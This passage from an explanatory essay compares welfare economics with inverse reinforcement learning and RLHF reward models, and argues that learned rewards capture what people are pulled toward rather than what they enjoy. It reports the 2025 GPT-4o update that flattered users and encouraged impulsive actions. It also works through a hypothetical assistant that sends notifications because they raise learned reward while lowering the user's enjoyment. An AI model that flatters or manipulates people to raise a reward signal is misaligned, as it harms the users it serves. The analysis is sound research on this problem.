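Bernheim uses cases like this to criticise the "revealed well-being" approach to welfare. On this approach, a person's well-being consists in achieving her objectives, and an economist can infer those objectives from her choices. If her choices are inconsistent, the economist adds a model of how her objectives lead to behaviour, including mistakes. Bernheim objects that different models can fit the same choices but attribute different objectives to her.

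One of his examples concerns impatience. Economists often model a person as if, on day *k*, she maximised

$$u(c_k) + \beta\left[\delta u(c_{k+1}) + \delta^2 u(c_{k+2}) + \dots\right]$$

where *u(c)* is the value of a day's consumption, *δ* is an ordinary discount for delay, and *β*, which is less than 1, is an extra discount on everything after today. (This *β* has nothing to do with the inverse temperature in a Boltzmann-rational model.) To keep the arithmetic simple, let *δ* be 1 and *β* be ½, so that every future day counts half as much as today. Offered a cake worth 6 today or a bigger one worth 10 tomorrow, she compares 6 with 5 and eats the small one now. If she must decide on Monday between the small cake on Thursday and the big one on Friday, she compares 3 with 5 and chooses to wait.

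A common explanation is that she really values all days equally but is irrationally drawn to whatever is immediate. If so, eating the small cake now is a mistake.

Bernheim points out that her choices also fit the opposite explanation. Perhaps she truly values a cake half as much with each day of delay, giving weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and an irrational anxiety about the future makes her overvalue everything beyond tomorrow. Eating the small cake on Thursday would then be correct, because it is worth 6 to her that day and the big cake on Friday is worth only 5. Her mistake would be Monday's plan to wait for the big cake, since by her true preferences the small cake was worth 0.75 to her on Monday and the big one only 0.625.

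In a third explanation, her behaviour is a daily bargain between a far-sighted planner and a doer who cares only about today. Bernheim says that the planner and the doer could just as well be a married couple.

One economist could tell her to lock the fridge and another could tell her to stop worrying about the future, and none of the choices she has made would contradict either of them. Bernheim doubts that psychology or neuroscience could settle the dispute. Research in those fields might identify her motives, but he doesn't see how it could show which of them are her preferences and which are interfering with those preferences.

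He therefore proposes to define welfare directly in terms of choice, without any theory of the objectives behind it. He gives three possible reasons for deferring to people's choices: they are good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference leads to better government, or choice deserves respect in itself. Only the first reason depends on a connection between what people choose and how well they fare.

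### Welfare as a definition

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a choice-based definition more combatively in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011, first circulated in 2005). They were responding to researchers in neuroeconomics, which brings psychology and neuroscience into economics. These researchers wanted to judge policies by the "true utility" that makes people happy rather than the "choice utility" that governs what they do.

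Economists study choices, so when someone proposes a new theory based on brain scans or questionnaires, Gul and Pesendorfer ask whether it predicts any new behaviour. If it does, economists can test it with choices, and if it doesn't, it adds nothing to the existing theory. Suppose, they say, that drug addicts turned out to buy drugs in a perfectly consistent way. It would be absurd to conclude that addicts have no separate emotional system in the brain, because neuroscientists make no claims about consistent demand. Gul and Pesendorfer consider it equally absurd to refute an economic model with evidence about the brain, because economists make no claims about the brain.

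In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer writes that the economist's notion of welfare "is a definition, not a theory". No discovery about happiness can disprove it, although someone may propose a different definition.

There is also a political argument for defining welfare this way. In a 1968 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026), the economist James Buchanan argues that an outside observer can judge whether a man is better or worse off only by watching what he chooses. Buchanan accepts that people make mistakes. But anyone who overrules their choices needs some other standard. Gul and Pesendorfer call using such a standard "social activism", because it means urging people to change their preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene. They would have economists take people's preferences as given and study how well institutions serve them.

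If welfare means only what a person chooses, then "she chose it" and "it is better for her" mean the same thing, so the inference from the first to the second is safe. Of the five premises, only consistency is still needed. Under this definition, the man with amnesia is equally well off with either toaster, and most of the cold-water volunteers are better off with the longer trial, but neither conclusion is about pain. Likewise, saying that the trip to Lisbon is better for the woman means only that she booked it, not that she will enjoy it.

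Economists don't always use "worse off" to mean only "without the thing they would have chosen". Kőszegi and Rabin observe in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that when economists teach students that interfering with free exchange can make people worse off, they assume that people tend to choose rationally to maximise their own well-being. Few students would find the lesson compelling if "worse off" had only the narrower meaning.

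Some critics also doubt that economists can do without evidence about minds. Econlib (2006) accepts that brain scans can't refute basic economics but points out that psychologists test the assumptions economists make about how likely people think various events are. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) gives an example from finance. Share prices swing more than standard models predict, either because investors' tolerance for risk changes or because their expectations are wrong. Prices alone can't show which, but a survey of investors' expectations might. The same post argues that choosing any standard of welfare requires a value judgement, so a standard based on choices is no more neutral than one based on happiness.

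In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Rubinstein and Salant argue that standard economics itself has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Suppose two friends are each deciding which café to go to. Both would most like to meet at the good café, then to meet at the bad one, and would least like to end up apart. Each goes where she expects the other to be. If they both go to the bad café, an economist will say that both would have been better off at the good one. But neither friend could ever choose between meeting at the good café and meeting at the bad one, because neither controls where the other goes. The economist's judgement therefore relies on a preference that their choices don't reveal.

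### Choice as evidence of welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for her, provided that she is concerned with her own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them. He doesn't define welfare as what people choose or prefer. On his view, the premises about her aims and expectations become conditions to check in each case. Someone buying her usual coffee probably meets both. The woman who gives her holiday money to famine relief fails the first, and the man with the toasters fails the second. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know something about each person's aims and expectations.

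If someone fails the conditions, an economist might try to work out what she would have chosen had she reasoned properly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* names Hausman among those who endorse this approach, but argues that the approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there may be no such agent to find. Suppose a man takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. He has made no error of logic in either case, so correcting his reasoning wouldn't show which he really prefers. An observer could still ask him, while he eats, how much he is enjoying the food.

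## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates

Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, has many versions, but most share the same steps:

1. The researcher lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. She treats these transition probabilities as known.
2. She records which action the person took in each state.
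3. She assumes a planner, which in this field means a procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. The simplest planner always takes the action with the highest expected total reward.
4. An algorithm searches for the reward function under which that planner would most probably have produced the record.

Suppose a woman at home for the afternoon decides every ten minutes whether to spend the next ten in the garden or the kitchen, and she always chooses the garden. Let *G* be the unknown reward for ten minutes in the garden and *K* the unknown reward for ten minutes in the kitchen. What an observer can learn about *G* and *K* depends on the planner he assumes.

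### Always choosing the best action

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person never makes a mistake. Write *a₁* for whatever she does in each state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their main result, which is that *a₁* is the best choice in every state exactly when, for every other action *a*,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

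Here *R* lists the reward of each state, *P* with a subscript is the table of transition probabilities for the action the subscript names, and *I* is the identity matrix. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The inverse matrix times *R* is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she keeps acting as she does. The condition therefore requires that her action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those she would reach by any other action.

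For the woman at home, the condition reduces to *G* ≥ *K*. An observer could watch her all summer and learn nothing more about the two rewards. Her behavior fits *G* = 5 and *K* = 3, but also *G* = −3 and *K* = −5. It even fits zero for both, since every policy is optimal when every reward is zero.

Ng and Russell add two rules of thumb for choosing among the candidate reward functions. They prefer functions that make the person's action much better than the next best one, within a cap on the size of any reward, and they penalise large rewards to keep the function simple. If the cap is 1 and the penalty is mild, the algorithm returns +1 for the garden and −1 for the kitchen. It would return the same numbers for a woman who adores the garden and for one who barely prefers it, because the researcher's cap determines the size of the numbers.

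### Usually choosing the better action

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), allow for mistakes. They assume that the person is trying to maximise her total reward and that her policy does not change over time, but that she only tends to choose well. The probability that she takes action *a* in state *s* is

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

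where *Q\*(s, a)* is the total reward she can expect if she takes *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. Researchers call this the Boltzmann-rational model. The constant *β*, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably she picks the better action. At zero she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she approaches the infallible person of Ng and Russell's model.

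Ramachandran and Amir combine these probabilities with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward function was before anyone watched her. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(R\mid \text{behaviour})\propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R)$$

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every reward function, which is useful because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Researchers can choose a prior that reflects an expectation that most states matter little, or that a few goals matter a great deal. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case in which the researcher knows the person's whole policy, assumes it is optimal, and uses a prior that favours rewards near zero.

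In this model, the size of a reward depends partly on how consistently the person chooses. Suppose the woman chooses the garden 90% of the time. If *β* is 1 and we ignore discounting and the prior, *G* exceeds *K* by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If she chooses it 99% of the time, the difference is about 4.6. The larger number means only that she goes to the garden more reliably, not that it gives her more pleasure.

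Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents in randomly generated environments. They had written the agents' reward functions themselves, so they could measure how close the estimates came, and their method did substantially better than Ng and Russell's. Because the agents had no feelings, the test could only show how well the method recovered the numbers that drove their behaviour.

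### Choosing among whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe a path *ζ* by a list of features *f*, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give each feature a weight in the list *θ*. Where actions have certain results, the probability of a path is

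$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Of all the ways of assigning probabilities that reproduce the person's average features, this one adds the fewest further assumptions, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to.

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. At each step, the direction of adjustment is the difference between the features of the real paths and the features the model expects:

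$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta$$

If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns. It stops adjusting the weights when the model's averages match the drivers'. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the model then performs as well as the drivers "regardless of the actual reward weights" the drivers were trying to optimise.

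"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ziebart et al., 2008) estimated the weights drivers place on road features from the GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips the model had not seen, its most probable route overlapped with the driver's real route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The learned weights therefore predict driving, but estimating and testing them required no information about whether the drivers enjoyed the routes.

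Modelling actions rather than paths also affects the learned reward. Suppose one road leads straight to the destination and another forks later into two routes, and a driver takes all three routes equally often. Ziebart and colleagues' model of paths gives the three routes equal rewards. The driver takes the forking road two thirds of the time, so under the Boltzmann-rational model of actions with *β* = 1, each of its routes must be worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the direct one. Both models are fitted to the same driving, so this difference comes entirely from the assumption about how the driver chooses.

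### Comparing two replies

Companies that train language models often collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. A rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers commonly fit a reward function *r* to these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

They then train the language model to produce replies with high learned reward.

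This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options, so the sum in the denominator has two terms. Here *β* is 1, and nothing happens after the choice, so *Q\** is the reward of the reply. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form to compare longer stretches of behaviour, adding up the rewards along each stretch.

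If the model is right, we can use how often raters err to estimate how far apart two replies are in reward. If raters pick one reply over another 73% of the time, its reward is higher by about 1, and if they pick it 88% of the time, by about 2. Raters who never erred would reveal only the order of the replies. These estimates depend heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed pattern.

A rater's choice may have little to do with how a reply would affect the person who asked for it. If raters tend to pick the longer of two replies without reading either to the end, the learned reward will increase with length.

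### The same model in economics

Economists have long fitted models of this kind, a practice they call structural estimation. They write down a model of how people decide, find the preferences that best fit the recorded choices, and use them to predict responses to policies that don't yet exist. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, an economist needs to know what investors are trading for as well as how they trade now, because the tax would change how they trade.

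The multinomial logit model is a standard tool for single choices and has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational model. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, present it as a possible account of how people infer each other's tastes. For example, if a friend sees a comedy, what you conclude about his taste in films depends on what else was showing. They asked participants to sort observed decisions by how strongly each indicated a preference, and the results supported the idea that people infer preferences by reasoning backwards from a model of how others decide.

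For choices that unfold over time, economists use dynamic discrete choice models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that these are equivalent to entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, a current form of the method in which the planner maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The bonus produces exponential choice probabilities much like those above. Kang presents John Rust's 1987 algorithm as one way to estimate the reward. The algorithm tries a reward function, solves the person's whole planning problem, compares the predicted choices with the real ones, and repeats. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 approach starts from the observed frequency of each choice, which avoids solving the problem again for every candidate reward function. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also treats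 the economists' and computer scientists' problems together.

Computer scientists often treat the randomness as error, while economists usually treat it as a part of utility they can't observe, such as a headache that makes the bus more attractive than cycling that morning. If these hidden influences follow a certain bell-like distribution, a person who always picks her best option will produce exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, so the same formula can describe her as well as someone who makes mistakes.

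### What the likelihood contains

All the versions that allow for imperfect choices rest on a likelihood, the probability of the recorded behaviour given a candidate reward function. For a series of actions it is

$$L(R)=\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R,p,T)$$

where *p* is the planner and *T* contains the transition probabilities. No term in it stands for how an outcome feels. Suppose two women have the same probability of choosing the garden, and one loves it there while the other is bored. Every candidate reward function has the same likelihood for both, so the method can't distinguish them.

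Feelings that change behaviour affect the estimate. If the first woman goes outside because she enjoys it, her enjoyment raises the learned reward for the garden. But a habit or an urge that sent her outside equally often would raise the learned reward by the same amount.

An observer can still form beliefs about her enjoyment if he has a view about how reward and enjoyment usually go together. Let *h* stand for how the garden feels to her, and suppose that *h* affects her behaviour only through *R*. Then

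$$P(h\mid \text{behaviour})=\sum_R P(h\mid R)\,P(R\mid \text{behaviour})$$

Her behaviour determines the second factor. The first is the probability that she enjoys something, given its weight in her choices, and he has to get that from somewhere else. He may be right that people usually enjoy what they pursue, but he can't test that by watching her go outside.

If something does alter behaviour, the researcher has to attribute it to the reward, the planner or noise. Suppose a commuter can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel that take equally long and cost the same. Taking the tunnel twice in a row could easily be chance, but someone choosing at random would take it twenty times in a row only about once in a million times. A commuter who does so may hate heights, be following an old habit, or wrongly believe that the bridge is closed. If the researcher has assumed a rational planner who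 knows the roads, only the reward can explain her choices, so the model will show a dislike of the bridge in all three cases.

In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues' model learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Part of that penalty could be real delay, but it could also reflect the effort of remembering the way or a habit of keeping to main roads. The model uses only the total to predict the route.

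Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, observe that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes behaviour is optimal or randomly imperfect, although human errors are often systematic. Under that assumption, inverse reinforcement learning will tend to interpret a repeated error as a preference. A researcher can instead build a particular bias into the planner, the model of how a person's reward leads to her behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't determine the right planner, and that the likelihood of a person's behaviour given her reward is undefined until the researcher makes some assumption about planners.

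### Constants, scales and reward shaping

Even with the right planner, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward for every step makes no difference if all courses of action last equally long or go on for ever, because it changes their values equally. If the person can end the task early, a bonus for every step would encourage her to prolong it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. In a Boltzmann-rational model it does change how reliably she takes that action, but doubling every reward and halving *β* leaves all the probabilities the same, so the scale of the rewards can't be determined if *β* is unknown.

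Reward shaping is less obvious. It means adding to the reward of each move a term that depends on where the move starts and ends:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential *Φ* can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. The formula adds the potential of each state she enters and subtracts it when she leaves, so the total reward along a path changes only by −*Φ* of the starting state. That change is the same for every path from there, so her best choice remains the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best choice without further assumptions about the environment.

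For the woman who drives to work by way of a bakery, one reward function might give +12 for arriving there. Another might give +112 for arriving and −100 for leaving. The first resembles a pleasant stop and the second a moment of intense pleasure followed by grief, but both add 12 to any route through the bakery. They therefore predict the same driving, and we can't even tell from her route when the reward comes.

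Observing her in different circumstances can distinguish these two functions. If she could sometimes work from the bakery all day, the second function predicts that she would drive for up to 112 minutes to get there, and the first only 12. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which the behavior of two people with the same rewards, acting in different environments or discounting the future differently, identifies those rewards up to an added constant. But if the state includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather, the rewards can't be identified to that degree however many people are observed. For example, a person may prefer summer to winter, as Rubinstein and Salant noted, but she can't make summer come sooner.

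Rolland and colleagues also restate a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy *π* under the entropy-regularised planner:

$$r(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The function *v*, the value of being in each state, is arbitrary, and choosing a different *v* amounts to reshaping the reward. If observations in other environments fix *v* completely, the reward follows from how often the person takes each action, where her actions lead, and how she discounts the future. Her feelings are still no easier to observe, because the extra observations are also of behaviour.

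Skalse and colleagues describe a case in which almost no ambiguity remains. Suppose an observer has unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length, the errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, and he knows *β*. He can then determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including its zero point, because he can compare a single step with an empty stretch. With *β* = 1, a step that someone chooses over the empty stretch 88% of the time has a reward of about 2, and one she chooses half the time has a reward of zero.

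Experienced utility also has a zero point, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but it may differ from the zero point of the learned reward. The smoker outside the pub chooses a cigarette over nothing, so the cigarette's learned reward is above zero, even though he dislikes smoking it.

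## How a Boltzmann-rational model counts wanting as reward

The Boltzmann-rational model has no term for a craving, so if a craving changes what a person does, the fitting procedure has to attribute the effect to either the rewards or the inverse temperature β. An example with invented numbers shows that the effect goes into the rewards.

A woman has a free half-hour every evening and spends it either on a walk or on a feed on her phone. She enjoys the walk at 2 and the feed at 1, on a scale where higher is better. On some evenings a notification arrives just before she decides. It adds 3 to the pull of the feed and nothing to her enjoyment of it, so on those evenings the feed's decision utility is 4. Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, except that the numbers in it are pulls rather than pleasures:

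$$P(\text{feed}\mid\text{notification})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-2)}}\approx 0.88 \qquad P(\text{feed}\mid\text{none})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2)}}\approx 0.27$$

A researcher who knows that β is 1 watches her on evenings with a notification. She takes the feed 88% of the time, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so his model assigns the feed a reward about 2 higher than the walk's. She actually enjoys the feed 1 less than the walk, so the model overestimates the difference by about 3, which is the pull of the notification.

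Suppose instead that notifications arrive on half the evenings and he doesn't record them. Overall she takes the feed about 57.5% of the time, so the model puts its reward 0.30 above the walk's. This error is smaller, but the order is still wrong. The model would rank the walk higher only if notifications arrived on fewer than about 38% of evenings, and even then it would understate how much more she likes the walk.

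### Why a different β does not help

Since β describes how error-prone she is, the researcher might hope to treat her evenings on the phone as errors by assuming a lower value. If he assumes a value *b* and she takes the feed with probability *p*, his estimate is

$$\hat r_{\text{feed}}-\hat r_{\text{walk}}=\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the evenings with a notification, this gives 4 if *b* is 0.5, 1 if *b* is 2, and 0.2 if *b* is 10. Every positive *b* gives the feed the higher reward, because *b* changes only the size of the difference. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that if a person acts with one inverse temperature and the learner assumes another, the learner recovers her reward multiplied by the ratio of the two.

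If *b* is zero, the model predicts a coin toss whatever the rewards are, so her choices carry no information about them. A negative *b* would reverse the order, but it describes someone who tends to choose what she likes less. Setting *b* to −2 happens to put the feed 1 below the walk on evenings with a notification, which is right, but it puts the feed 0.5 above the walk on quiet evenings, which is wrong.

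The same problem appears if the researcher already knows how much she enjoys each activity and only has to fit β to her behaviour. If she enjoys the feed 1 unit less than the walk, the model's probability that she chooses the feed is 1/(1 + e^β), which is at most one half for any non-negative β. The model therefore can't account for her choosing the feed 88% of the time, because it treats her errors as random, while the notification always pushes her toward the feed.

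The Boltzmann formula implies that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A two-option example can't test this property because, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes, any choice between only two actions satisfies it trivially. But adding a third option wouldn't expose the craving here. If the woman also had a book that she enjoys at 1, she would pick the walk about 2.7 times as often as the book with or without a notification, because the notification takes time from both in equal proportion.

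### Letting β vary from choice to choice

Letting β vary between choices can restore the correct order, which a single β can't do. Suppose the researcher knows which evenings had a notification and sets β to 0.1 for those and 1 for the rest. The early evenings on the phone then have little weight in the fit, which puts the feed's reward 0.80 below the walk's, close to the true difference of 1. If half the evenings have notifications, any β below about 0.61 for those evenings puts the walk first.

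Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, using questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In a well-known problem of this type, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist. Many people pick the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

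To simulate biased raters, Horter and colleagues made the wrong answer win three comparisons out of four. They fitted reward models to the results, then trained a language model with those reward models. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or set at random, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training.

They then had another language model judge how likely it was that each verdict resulted from a bias, and they lowered β where that seemed likely. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

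So the correction came from the judge, and β was only the means of applying it. Likewise, the researcher must already believe that an evening with a notification is a poor guide to what the woman enjoys. He must also apply that belief carefully. Horter and colleagues set β according to the answer the rater chose, so that a rater who resisted the temptation would still count in full. If the researcher did the same and ignored only the evenings when a notification arrived and she took the feed, he would keep all her walks but discard many of her evenings on the phone. His fit would then put the feed 1.15 below the walk, which is a little too low.

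The bigger difference is that anyone who knows some probability can check the answer to the Linda problem, but nobody has a correct answer to check the woman's evenings against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend it because decades of psychological experiments have established the biases they correct. That defence is weaker when the preference being overruled is a liking for one's phone.

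### Treating the notification as part of the situation

The obvious fix is to record the notifications and fit evenings with and without one separately, as different states. The feed's fitted reward is then 2 higher than the walk's on evenings with a notification and 1 lower on evenings without one.

To turn these differences into rewards, he has to fix the reward of one option, and it seems reasonable to assume that a notification doesn't change how good a walk is. If he holds the walk at 2 in both states, the feed is worth 1 on a quiet evening and 4 on an evening with a notification. This model predicts her behaviour much better than the one that ignored notifications, since it gives the correct 88% with a notification and 27% without, instead of 57.5% every night. But in this model a notification makes the feed four times as good, when she enjoys the feed at 1 either way.

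The error matters more once somebody acts on the model. Suppose an assistant on her phone can decide whether to send notifications, and its designers have built it to maximise her expected learned reward. The possibilities are:

| | Expected learned reward | Expected enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| No notification | 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 2 = 1.73 | 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 2 = 1.73 |
| Notification | 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 2 = 3.76 | 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 = 1.12 |

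The assistant sends a notification every evening. Learned reward more than doubles, while her enjoyment falls by about a third. She then spends most of her evenings on the feed, as the model predicted, so the designers would see no sign of a mistake in her behaviour.

This result depends on holding the walk's reward at 2. The researcher could instead have held the feed's reward at 1, reasoning that it contains the same posts whether or not the phone buzzes. The walk would then be worth 2 on quiet evenings and −1 after a notification. The expected learned reward with a notification would be only 0.76, so the assistant wouldn't send one. Both versions predict the same choices. She chooses between the feed and the walk but doesn't choose whether a notification comes, so her choices can't determine how good evenings with a notification are compared with quiet ones.

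In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records immediate approval rather than craving,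 and users may well have enjoyed the flattery when they read it. The case resembles the notification only in that the company optimised a response that people gave in the moment and found that it was a poor guide to what served them.

### A model of incentive salience

The figure of 3 for the notification was invented, but neuroscientists have proposed equations for how much a cue adds. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues start from a standard theory of learning in which an animal gradually builds an estimate *V* of the total reward that follows each cue. *V* changes only with new experience of the reward, so an earlier proposal that equated wanting with *V* cannot explain why the salt-deprived rats were drawn to a salt cue before they had tasted salt again.

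Zhang and colleagues therefore keep *V* as it is and add a factor κ (kappa), which depends on the animal's present state, such as hunger or the effect of a drug. At the moment when it meets a cue, the cue's motivational value is

$$\tilde V(s_t)=\tilde r(r_t,\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where *r_t* is the reward the animal has learned to expect now, *γ* discounts later rewards, and the first term on the right takes one of two forms:

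$$\text{multiplicative: } \tilde r=\kappa r_t \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \tilde r=r_t+\ln\kappa$$

If κ is 1, wanting equals the learned value. Hunger or a sensitised dopamine system raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. The animal's memory of the reward and its predictions can stay the same while κ changes.

Modeling how a repulsive cue becomes attractive requires the additive form. Adding a constant shifts the values of three salt solutions without changing their order. Multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative value positive, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order, making the most disgusting solution the most attractive.

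To test the model, Zhang and colleagues analysed an experiment in which rats received one cue, then a second, then sugar. The multiplicative form gives the first cue a value of *γr*, because the sugar is still a step away, and the second cue a value of *κr*. Anything that raises κ should therefore act mainly on the second cue. When the researchers gave rats amphetamine, or had sensitised them to it a month before, neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, fired more, especially to the second cue. This is reasonable evidence that κ acts immediately, but weaker evidence for the exact equations, because Zhang and colleagues choose between the two forms according to the situation and concede that the multiplicative one might also explain the salt experiment.

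What would a Boltzmann-rational fit return if κ governed the woman's pull towards the feed? Let *r_f* and *r_w* be how much she enjoys the feed and the walk, and assume that neither affects the rest of her evening. The fit recovers the difference in pull, which is

$$\text{additive: } \hat r_f-\hat r_w=(r_f-r_w)+\ln\kappa$$

$$\text{multiplicative: } \hat r_f-\hat r_w=(r_f-r_w)+(\kappa-1)\,r_f$$

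In both cases the first term is the true difference in enjoyment and the second is the craving, but the fit returns only their sum. The notification's pull of 3 corresponds to a κ of about 20 in the additive form and 4 in the multiplicative form. The feed overtakes the walk when κ exceeds 2.7 in the additive form and 2 in the multiplicative form.

The two forms agree about the feed but not about other things on her phone. Suppose that she enjoys a video app at 0.5 and an argument with strangers at −1, and that each has its own notification with the same κ as the feed's. Against a walk worth 2, they compare as follows:

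| Option | Enjoyment | Learned reward, additive | How often she picks it | Learned reward, multiplicative | How often she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1 | 4 | 88% | 4 | 88% |
| Video app | 0.5 | 3.5 | 82% | 2 | 50% |
| Argument | −1 | 2 | 50% | −4 | 0.2% |

Under the multiplicative form, the learned reward is most inflated for the things she enjoys most, and it never makes an unpleasant thing look good. Only the additive form could describe a person who goes back to something that hurts, or a rat that goes back to an electrified rod. Under that form, a Boltzmann fit would assign the argument the same reward as the walk.

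Zhang and colleagues point out that shifting or rescaling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so κ would do no harm if it applied to everything at once. A craving distorts the fit because it affects only some rewards. Zhang and colleagues treat κ as specific to one appetite and its cues, which would explain why drug addicts mostly want drugs and binge eaters mostly want food. They allow some spillover, as when people addicted to cocaine also become compulsive about sex.

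Zhang and colleagues note that the multiplicative form of κ gives essentially the formula economists use for impatience, in which a person puts an extra discount on everything after today. Suppose she can have a cake worth 6 now or one worth 10 tomorrow. If κ is 2 and there is no ordinary discounting, κ doubles the small cake's pull to 12, which exceeds the large one's 10, so she eats the small one. If she decides on Monday between the small cake on Thursday and the large one on Friday, neither is in front of her, so κ doesn't apply. She compares 6 with 10 and decides to wait. Bernheim explained these same choices in three ways, and craving for whatever is within reach is a fourth explanation.

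A high κ doesn't always mean the learned reward is too high. In the salt-deprived rats, liking rose along with wanting, as it probably does for a hungry man's dinner. The equations for the fit would look the same as for the notification, except that *r_f* would have risen too.

### Formal results on wrong models

If "reward" means pull, and the researcher records the notifications, the Boltzmann-rational model describes the woman perfectly. If it means enjoyment, the model is misspecified, meaning that it misdescribes how the data arose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction between two uses of the method. Someone trying to find out what a person wants needs the inferred reward to match her real preferences, but an engineer who wants a robot to imitate her doesn't much mind whether it does,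 provided that the robot behaves well.

Theorists have studied how inaccurate a model of someone's choices can be before the conclusions drawn from it fail. They assume that the person has a true reward function and compare it with the one the method returns. If we treat her enjoyment as the true reward, their theorems apply to cravings.

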